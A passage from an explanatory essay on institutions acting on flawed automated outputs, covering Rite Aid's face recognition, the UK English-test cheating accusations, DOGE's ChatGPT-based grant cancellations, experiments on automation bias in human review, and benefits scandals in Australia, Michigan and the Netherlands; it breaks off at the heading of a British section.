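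Rite Aid's contract with its first supplier disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the product. According to the complaint, an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the alerts they received generally left out the system's confidence score, so a weak match looked the same as a strong one.

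The alerts contained strong evidence of errors. One person's entry in the database produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops across the country. Staff in the Bronx created another entry that produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and it was always "Bad Match". Across the whole programme, they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The FTC said staff acted on false matches by following customers, ordering them out and calling the police. In one shop they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

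Rite Aid disagreed with the FTC's allegations about face recognition, according to Zboraj in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*. The company had filed for bankruptcy two months before the complaint, and it settled, so no trial tested the FTC's account. The main term of the proposed settlement was a five-year ban on using the technology, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023).

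### The English-test affair

The Home Office accused Mosaraf Hossain and tens of thousands of other people of cheating in the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC). In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed undercover footage from two test centres, where stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates and invigilators read out the answers to multiple-choice questions. At the Home Office's request, ETS, the American non-profit that runs the exam, searched its recordings for more cheating. The fullest account of what followed is the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

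ETS used software to look for the same voice in tests by supposedly different people, which would suggest a professional stand-in. The software flagged 88% of about 66,500 tests worldwide. Two trained listeners checked each flag, confirmed 58% of them and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS also reclassified some results to fit the pattern at the test centre, so where a candidate sat the exam could affect whether she came under suspicion. Of roughly 58,500 British tests, ETS classed 58% as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable", and cleared only 2,222.

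In June 2014 five British civil servants, none of them an expert, visited ETS, listened to a small number of recordings and relied on ETS's assurances. The Home Office had legal advice that the evidence was sufficient, and cancelled visas for two years before seeking an expert opinion on the software. It had already let ETS's licence to run the tests expire after the *Panorama* programme, but still trusted ETS to identify who had cheated.

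People with questionable results could take a new test if they wanted to extend their visas. The Home Office did not offer this to people with invalid results, because it assumed they had all cheated. A new test would have produced some independent evidence about the people facing the most serious accusation, though it would not have proved anyone innocent, since fluent speakers sometimes use stand-ins too.

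Nobody knows how many of the accused were innocent. In 2015 an expert working for the National Union of Students suggested that such software could misjudge 1% to 20% of recordings, and human listeners up to 30%. The Home Office's own expert concluded in 2016 that well under 1% of the people with invalid results were innocent. He assumed that the 2% error rate from a pilot on a different ETS exam also applied to TOEIC. He then reasoned that listeners strict enough to reject 42% of the software's flags would have removed most of the errors. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

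The listeners' rejection of 42% of the software's flags could just as well mean that the 2% error rate was wrong. If only 2% of the flags were errors, the listeners must have been extremely cautious to reject so many. Or the software may have done much worse on TOEIC than on the exam used in the pilot. ETS ran no pilot or control group for TOEIC that could have shown which explanation was right.

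The tests taken outside the UK give a rough upper limit on false accusations in Britain. ETS classed 7% of about 8,000 overseas tests as invalid. Even if all of those candidates were honest, the process wrongly accused only 7% of them. At that rate, it would have produced at most about 1,800 false accusations in Britain, or 5% of the invalid results there. The true limit could be higher, because there were more British recordings to compare and so more chances of a false match. The calculation also leaves out recordings filed under the wrong name.

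Misfiled recordings were a serious possibility, because criminals ran some of the test centres. Hossain and the two other claimants in the 2026 case accept that the voice on their recording is not theirs. This could mean that they sent stand-ins or that a corrupt centre replaced their recordings. The audio files lacked the original time, date and location stamps that would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

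The evidence of widespread cheating is nevertheless strong. The National Audit Office found that 92% of invalid tests had scores typical of a fluent speaker, while the scores of people whom ETS had cleared followed an ordinary bell curve. By April 2019 courts had convicted 25 people over the frauds. One gang controlled three colleges in Manchester and charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180. The auditors concluded that large-scale cheating had probably occurred, but they found no evidence that the Home Office had looked for wrongly accused people. It had not investigated, for example, why 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scores too low for study in the UK. The Home Office suggested that some visas required only low scores. It saw no significant risk to innocent people, partly because its expert had estimated that errors were rare.

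By March 2019 more than 11,000 people with invalid or questionable results had left the country, about 2,500 of them by force, although some may have left for unrelated reasons. People with invalid results had won 2,664 appeals, equal to 8% of all invalid results. Of all the appeals judges had decided, including those over questionable results, the accused had won 40%. These figures are a poor guide to how many were innocent, because many of the accused never appealed, some could appeal only from abroad, and those who won often did so on human rights grounds, such as having a British child. The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing in only the first 385 cases. In 17% of them the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the cheating was unproven.

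Official opinion of the evidence has changed repeatedly. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, thought it just strong enough to require an answer from the accused. Three years later a parliamentary group called it "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir*. In 2022 the Upper Tribunal found the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" and put its false positive rate at 3% at most. If that means 3% of the invalid results, up to about 1,000 tests were wrongly judged invalid. The tribunal gave some good reasons, including that only candidates and test centres working together had a motive to submit a stand-in's recording. But it also relied on the supplier's reputation, reasoning that ETS could not have kept its international business if its administration were unreliable.

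The Home Office still considers the evidence reliable. Its staff guidance, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), quotes a 2024 tribunal decision that distinguished the ETS affair from the Post Office scandal, in which managers trusted faulty accounting software over the people who ran its branches. The tribunal had seen no evidence of similar bugs at ETS.

Twenty-three people have sued the Home Office for damages through one law firm, and 13 of those claims had settled by June 2026. That month Williams ruled that the Home Office could not repeat its accusation of fraud against two claimants who had won their tribunal appeals, because it had chosen not to challenge those decisions. It can still accuse Hossain, whose appeal ended in 2019 when the Home Office gave him permission to stay in the UK the day before the appeal was due to be heard again. Williams rejected the suggestion that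 it did this to avoid losing. Hossain sat the test in June 2012, and there is still no valid ruling on whether he cheated. Williams also held that the tribunal's findings in other people's cases are not admissible in these claims. Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*, by the claimants' barristers, points out that the Home Office will therefore have to prove its case.

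### Asking ChatGPT which grants to cancel

The Home Office had to wait for ETS to analyse its recordings, but an official with a general-purpose language model can type in a question and start sorting people the same afternoon. In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, after officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, used ChatGPT to identify grants that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The officials did not tell ChatGPT how they defined DEI, according to Kornfield's *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The law firm Feldesman says in *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* that they identified grants as DEI-related based on terms such as "history", "culture" and "identity", which could describe much of the humanities.

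Nobody could check ChatGPT's answers without a definition of DEI. Whether Ruth Pell under-declared her wages is a matter of fact, but whether a history project promotes DEI depends on what the person asking means by it. The officials could have written a definition, had people classify a sample of grants by hand, and compared the results with ChatGPT's. The ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs, has made available a spreadsheet of DOGE's review of the grants. Such a list can show which grants the officials selected, but not that they applied a consistent standard.

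On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon decided the case on other grounds, ruling that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to order them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them, and the agency has begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint, but McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. Even a flawless list of grants with disfavoured viewpoints would not have made the cancellations constitutional.

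### When a supplier's evidence is enough

Institutions can fairly say that they cannot test every tool themselves. A small council has no facilities for testing, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of councils to repeat the same test. Even a large ministry may not have the access it needs to test a tool. The National Audit Office, for example, accepted that the Home Office had no way to check ETS's classifications directly.

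People rely on other people's tests all the time, often with good reason. A hospital doesn't verify the chemistry of every blood test it buys, because a regulator with no stake in the sale has already examined the evidence. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical devices strongly emphasize how well the product performs. An institution can reasonably rely on a supplier's evidence when someone independent has reviewed it and it covers the same task, similar people and the threshold the institution will use. If the contract disclaims all the supplier's responsibility for errors, as Rite Aid's did, the buyer should at least ask to see test results.

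The amount of evidence an institution needs also depends on the harm a wrong action would do, just as it does for a single flag. The Home Office had good reason to suspend the test centres at once, since it had video of the fraud and could reverse a suspension. Its evidence against individual students was much weaker, and many of them had left the country before anyone properly examined that evidence.

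An institution that cannot inspect a system can often ask for a simple test of its outputs. The Home Office could have refused to act on ETS's list until ETS had tested its process on 300 volunteers whose identities it had confirmed. ETS would have recorded the volunteers, then used the same software and the same listeners to check their recordings against the full archive. If the process had classed none of the 300 as invalid, its false positive rate would probably have been below 1%. This test would not have detected misfiled recordings, but it would have replaced the 2% figure taken from another exam with a measurement from this one.

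## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The Home Office's expert trusted ETS's list partly because two listeners had checked every recording the software flagged. Most institutions that use software to make decisions about people offer a similar reassurance that the software only recommends and a person decides. This protects someone like Ruth Pell only if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. In most experiments people do this badly, although staff in at least one real agency did it fairly well.

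### What the rules promise

Much of the law on government algorithms depends on human reviewers. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can get around such a rule by having an employee click "approve". Another 14 emphasise human discretion, for example by giving staff the final decision or encouraging them to override a score.

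The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them. The reviewer must be able to overrule the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. He argues that the first two conditions do little good in practice and that the third is very hard to meet.

### Why a caseworker agrees

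Pell's caseworker reviews forty files a day, which leaves at most twelve minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, and a call to the school's payroll office could take all twelve. His screen also shows nothing independent of the wage record that produced the flag. Police similarly lack an independent check when they ask a witness to confirm a face match from a line-up built around that match.

Even a caseworker with doubts may lack the authority to act on them, or may believe, as Idaho's appeal reviewers did, that the formula is beyond his expertise. Disagreeing is also riskier for him. He can blame the software if he follows the flag and Pell is innocent, but he will be held responsible if he overrules it and she turns out to have cheated. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania built a mild form of this imbalance into its child-abuse hotline. When a family had a very high risk score, staff could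 send an investigator on their own authority but needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without sending one.

Automation bias adds to these pressures and produces two kinds of error. Operators make an *error of commission* when they act on a wrong output despite evidence against it, and an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, where pilots in highly automated cockpits relied on the instruments' prompts instead of looking for information themselves. Reviewing flagged files can reduce errors of commission, but reducing errors of omission requires someone to open the unflagged files too.

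### Giving people wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong outputs and counting how many accept them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on doctors, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

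Part of that gap exists because good suggestions helped, rather than because bad ones did harm. A system that is wrong about 30% of mammograms is also an unusually severe test. But most of these specialists still went wrong even though they had the image in front of them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that gives a better comparison because it includes a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

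In another experiment, reported in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed real cases, then tried again after seeing a language model's own output. When that output was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. They also tended to rate the misleading outputs poorly, so some apparently sensed a problem but did not find the right diagnosis. The estimates are very imprecise, and an unchanged answer may only mean that a physician ignored the output.

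A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting outputs that are right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was correct 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They also followed about 61% of the wrong advice. At best they were right in 63.9% of trials, so they would have done better by always following the AI. Richer displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

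For a yes-or-no decision, the condition for review to reduce the number of errors is simple. Let a be the share of outputs that are right, w the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrules, and r the share of right outputs that she overrules. Review helps only if

(1 − a) × w > a × r

In that experiment, w was about 39% and r about 28%. Suppose that Pell's agency had reviewers like this, and 1,000 flags of which 28% were right. The reviewers would cancel 281 of the 720 wrong flags and 78 of the 280 right ones, which is a clear improvement. If 95% of the flags were right, they would cancel 20 of the 50 wrong flags and 266 of the 950 right ones. Poor reviewers are therefore most useful when the system is bad, but even in the first case, more than two-thirds of the claimants whom the agency went on to suspend would still be eligible. The rates come from a different task, so the example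 only illustrates how the formula works.

Many oversight policies recommend explanations to help reviewers catch AI mistakes, but experiments give little support for this. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the reader any new way to check it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on tutoring decisions and found that they were more likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions when written reasoning was added. Highlighting the relevant passages made no notable difference.

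Pell's caseworker only has to notice that he does not know whether she cheated, and make a phone call. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that the AI's output itself makes this less likely. Across five experiments, merely having access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy made participants consult the AI less and admit ignorance somewhat more, but they still admitted it far less often than people without AI. These results are surprising because people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it.

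### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose "cognitive surrender", a stronger idea than automation bias, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They argue that this differs from using a calculator because the person hands over the judgement as well as the work.

Researchers gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short rationale. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Their average confidence was also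 higher, at 77% compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people choose the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, averaged over all puzzles, including the many on which people never opened the chatbot.

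In a second experiment, half the participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, but the time limit did not reliably make people worse at telling good AI answers from bad ones. Pell's caseworker would need more time to call the school, but more time alone might not make him doubt the score.

In a third experiment, some participants received a small payment for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants overrode 20.0%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but rewards alone had only a limited effect in the experiments on suspending judgement, so the feedback may account for much of the difference. Caseworkers at an agency that suspends benefits before establishing the facts rarely get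 such feedback.

The results show that participants' accuracy followed the chatbot's, but they are weaker evidence that participants stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave recorded answers and confidence, so a participant who read the chatbot's rationale closely and was persuaded would produce the same data as one who copied the answer without thinking. The participants were also solving puzzles, with no case file to consult, and nobody's rent depended on their answers.

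### The hotline staff who overruled the score

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, where staff on the child-abuse hotline decide which calls need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. A software fault made some facts about families come back as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The county later discovered the fault and was open about it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could therefore compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. The data covered 11,802 calls and families' cases between January 2015 and December 2017, before and after the tool arrived.

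Staff used the tool. Before it arrived, they sent investigators in 58% of the cases it would have placed in its highest category, and afterwards they did so in 71%. But they did not follow it blindly, and they evidently picked up real problems that the score had missed. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then found grounds to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

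Staff were much less effective at protecting families whose scores were too high than children whose risk the tool had underestimated. When the screen wrongly placed a family in the highest category, staff still ordered an investigation 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all families placed there. At lower scores, they showed little sign of correcting for overestimates. Caution about children may explain some of this gap, and a family with an inflated score could still need a visit because of what the caller had said. The corrected score is also a prediction, so it may be wrong too.

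De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why review worked as well as it did. Staff had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. They also saw only a number, with no explanation or list of the facts behind it. Such a list might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records. The researchers could not test these reasons separately, and they did not establish whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

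*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites one study in which Allegheny's staff reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding it, and another in which they received very little information about how it worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of figuring it out. Their distrust may have helped them correct the tool's mistakes, which official policies expect training and explanations to do.

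### Why the findings differ

Experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, first released in 2021, seem to contradict the work on automation bias. Members of the public made decisions about teachers using the same prediction, presented as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. With either source, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A further experiment with Dutch civil servants found neither automation bias nor stereotyping. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

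These results are compatible with the radiologists' errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a person, while Dratsch and colleagues tested whether people notice when a machine is wrong. Someone who trusts both sources equally could still accept every mistake either makes. The finding about stereotypes is more worrying for affected people, because it means review may correct errors for some groups and leave them in place for others. Green cites similar evidence from American courts, where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

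Some of the other differences come from the kind of evidence reviewers can see. Allegheny's staff had a caller's account, which did not come from the database that had failed. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read too, with no outside evidence to contradict its suggestion.

Reviewers' expectations also affect whether they catch mistakes. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row and came to trust the product just before it began to fail. An agency encourages similar trust when it tells caseworkers how accurate a system is but not what share of its flags are right. Police in London judged live face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, according to a 2020 study that Green cites. An officer who knew the true rate would at least have a reason to look for other evidence.

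### 1.2 seconds and 20 seconds

In two disputed cases, journalists reported that reviewers spent almost no time on each decision. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the diagnosis wasn't one for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster, and that the checks came after treatment and so denied nobody care.

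In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

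Cigna's figure is firmer because it is an average from internal company records, while Lavender's is one officer's account of his own work. A short review can be adequate, since a clerk can spot a missing signature in a second, but its value depends on which errors it can catch. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. At Cigna, 1.2 seconds was too short for a doctor to exercise medical judgement. If the task was only to match codes, as the company's reply suggests, the doctor's signature added nothing to the software's work.

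### Does review make a bad system look respectable?

Green argues that ineffective review is harmful because it makes people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. His main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Despite concerns about the tool's errors and biases, the court allowed judges to consult its scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is pointless unless it sometimes changes sentences, and that it has to be good enough to do so. The ruling let the court avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

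Review also gives an institution someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false face match, the suppliers and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had chosen to use the technology. In Angela Lipps's case, the manufacturer said that trained professionals had to corroborate its software's results independently. Vagle argues that AI tools can help police avoid accountability in this way, intentionally or not. Reviewers are closest to the mistake but usually have no say over which system the institution buys, where it sets the threshold or how many files they must clear in a day.

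Allegheny County defended its tool by pointing to its staff's willingness to use their own discretion. Green distrusts this kind of reassurance, but here it was partly true, because the staff did catch many of the tool's errors. This makes Green's argument harder to assess.

Whether weak review does harm on balance depends on what the institution would do without it. If Pell's agency would otherwise abandon its system, then review keeps a bad system running. If it would otherwise suspend every flagged claimant automatically, even poor reviewers would spare some innocent people. Green shows that officials and courts use human oversight to justify these systems, but he doesn't show how many they would have dropped without it. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of review works before relying on it, rather than have governments just remove the reviewers.

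Some forms of human review look promising. Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions when they had to record a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. That order would stop the "87" from influencing the caseworker's first reading of Pell's file. It would probably also help if the agency established the facts in a sample of cases and promptly told the caseworker the results.

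An agency could test whether its caseworkers catch errors by planting flags it knows to be wrong among the real ones, holding back any action on the planted flags, and counting how many the caseworkers reject. Counting how often caseworkers disagree with the system is a much poorer test. European and British data protection guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. That is a sensible warning, but an agency could satisfy the guidance with reviewers who reject flags at random.

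## What happens to people whom a benefits system wrongly flags?

When Australia and Michigan automated their searches for overpaid benefits, they removed staff from most decisions. In the Netherlands and Britain, officials still decided whose payments to stop. Both approaches harmed thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Of the four systems, only a Dutch risk model used machine learning. The Australian and Michigan systems applied fixed rules, and the British one compared two sets of records.

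### Australia: a year's pay divided by 26

The Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, into the scheme. Her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how the scheme calculated a debt.

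Australian benefits depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, sometimes a whole year. When that total didn't match what the claimant had declared, the benefits department told her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights and recalculated her benefit.

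Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly declaring that she earns nothing. Her employer correctly reports paying her A$26,000 that year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she had no income. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The system then calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 each fortnight and demands A$5,850, although she owes nothing. A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$6,435.

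Ruth Pell's trouble also began with a correct total and a wrong date, but in her case the cause was one payroll office's late return. Robodebt routinely assigned people's wages to the wrong dates because it averaged them. Averaging is accurate only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and government data showed that almost nobody with earnings did, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Professor Whiteford, who analysed those data for the Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

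For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the claimant and, if questions remained, required the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, the department set out to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from just three tax years, and it dropped these checks. It treated the employer's figure as sufficient grounds for a debt unless the claimant could disprove it.

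Disproving an alleged debt was often impractical. The scheme went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and it sent letters to former claimants at addresses they might have left years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected that most people would not reply and that averaging would settle most cases.

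The software had its own faults, such as sometimes counting the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. But averaging income would have created false debts even if the software had worked perfectly, and it was also unlawful. Lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014 that the law required actual fortnightly income. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunal members later rejected averaged debts in many individual appeals, but the scheme continued.

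The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 per person. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but income averaging could not establish who or by how much. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

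By then many people had paid. The department deducted money from current benefits, sent debt collectors after former claimants who did not respond, and could seize their tax refunds. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the Commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Commission found at least three known suicides had resulted from the scheme and was confident there had been other such tragedies. Two of the dead were Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22, whose mothers gave evidence. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* quotes the Commission's conclusion that individual deaths may have led to internal reviews of those cases, but never to a substantive review of the scheme. A review of one person's file could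 identify a badly handled phone call or a missed warning and still leave income averaging in place for everyone else.

### Michigan: silence counted as fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. According to the claimants' allegations, as set out by a US appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS also spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter and flagged anyone who had reported no income for some of those weeks. A woman who worked in January and February and lost her job in March would fit that pattern without having misreported anything.

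Robodebt usually produced a debt, but MiDAS could produce a finding of fraud, which means the person intended to deceive. It sent claimants an online questionnaire asking whether they had deliberately given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, and gave them ten days to answer. Many had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. If they did not reply, the system determined that they had committed fraud. Until August 2015, it could turn a mismatch into a fraud finding without any employee opening the file.

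The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times that amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

The state later reviewed its own findings, and published totals differ because they come from different stages of that review. Raji and colleagues' figure of "more than 20,000" matches an early stage that covered 22,427 findings made by the software alone. The agency withdrew about 93% of them. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports a fuller review, which covered 40,195 findings by the software alone, of which 85% were wrong, and 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part, of which 44% were wrong. That makes about 44,000 wrong findings out of 62,784, about 34,000 of them by the software alone. The often-quoted figure of 40,000 people is a rounded version of these larger totals.

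These numbers count only findings of fraud, so some people whom the agency cleared may still have owed it a smaller sum because an honest mistake on a form had led to an overpayment. The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't measure how much the employees helped, since they may have dealt with different kinds of cases. Still, nearly half (44%) of the fraud findings that involved an employee were wrong.

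The agency could take wages and tax refunds without first going to court, so many people discovered the accusation when money went missing. It told Grant Bauserman that he owed nearly $20,000, took his tax refunds, and only later withdrew the finding. He became the lead plaintiff in a class action that the state eventually settled. Other people accused of fraud declared bankruptcy. A fraud finding also threatened people's chances of getting a job.

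### The Netherlands: a risk score and a merciless law

The Dutch tax authority's use of a racist algorithm explains only part of the childcare benefits scandal, though people often blame the scandal on it.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and settled the final amount afterwards. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection regulator later ruled this discriminatory and fined the authority. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials were not told why the model had scored someone highly. The score therefore gave them a reason for suspicion but nothing specific to check.

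Officials used the model to choose whom to check, not to calculate debts, and many of the affected families came to their attention by another route. After a fraud by Bulgarian gangs caused a political outcry in 2013, the authority set up teams to investigate childcare agencies that it suspected of helping parents to cheat. When a team suspected an agency, officials could stop the benefits of every parent who used it. In one case in 2014, they did this to more than 200 families. Some officials assumed that 80% of the people in such a group were fraudsters. Nobody had measured this rate, and an official who assumed it could treat a missing receipt as confirmation of fraud.

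The size of the demands ruined families, and it resulted from how officials and judges then read the law. Suppose a mother received €10,000 towards childcare in a year and had to contribute €1,000 herself, but could prove she had paid only €900. Officials would reclaim the whole €10,000 rather than adjust for the missing €100. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Officials could also label a parent's conduct as "intent or gross negligence", often on very little evidence, and parents with that label could not get an affordable payment plan.

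A fairer and more accurate model would have spared some families an investigation, including some that the actual model flagged for being foreign. But a parent correctly flagged for a €100 mistake would still have faced a demand for €10,000. If the law had required a proportionate repayment, the same biased model would still have discriminated and wasted people's time, but far fewer people would have lost their homes.

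This history makes it impossible to give a false positive rate for the Dutch model. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Nearly 70,000 later applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. These figures cover any wrongful treatment by the authority, including group investigations, unjustified labels and disproportionate demands, so they do not show how many people the model flagged or how often it was wrong.

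Parents commonly faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, and many lost jobs, homes or marriages while trying to pay. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. More than a thousand children of affected families were at some point taken into care. The national statistics office compared these families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made removal more likely, though many Dutch people blame it for the removals. The comparison cannot rule out that the debts were the deciding factor in some cases.

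### Britain: 23,794 families and a missing check

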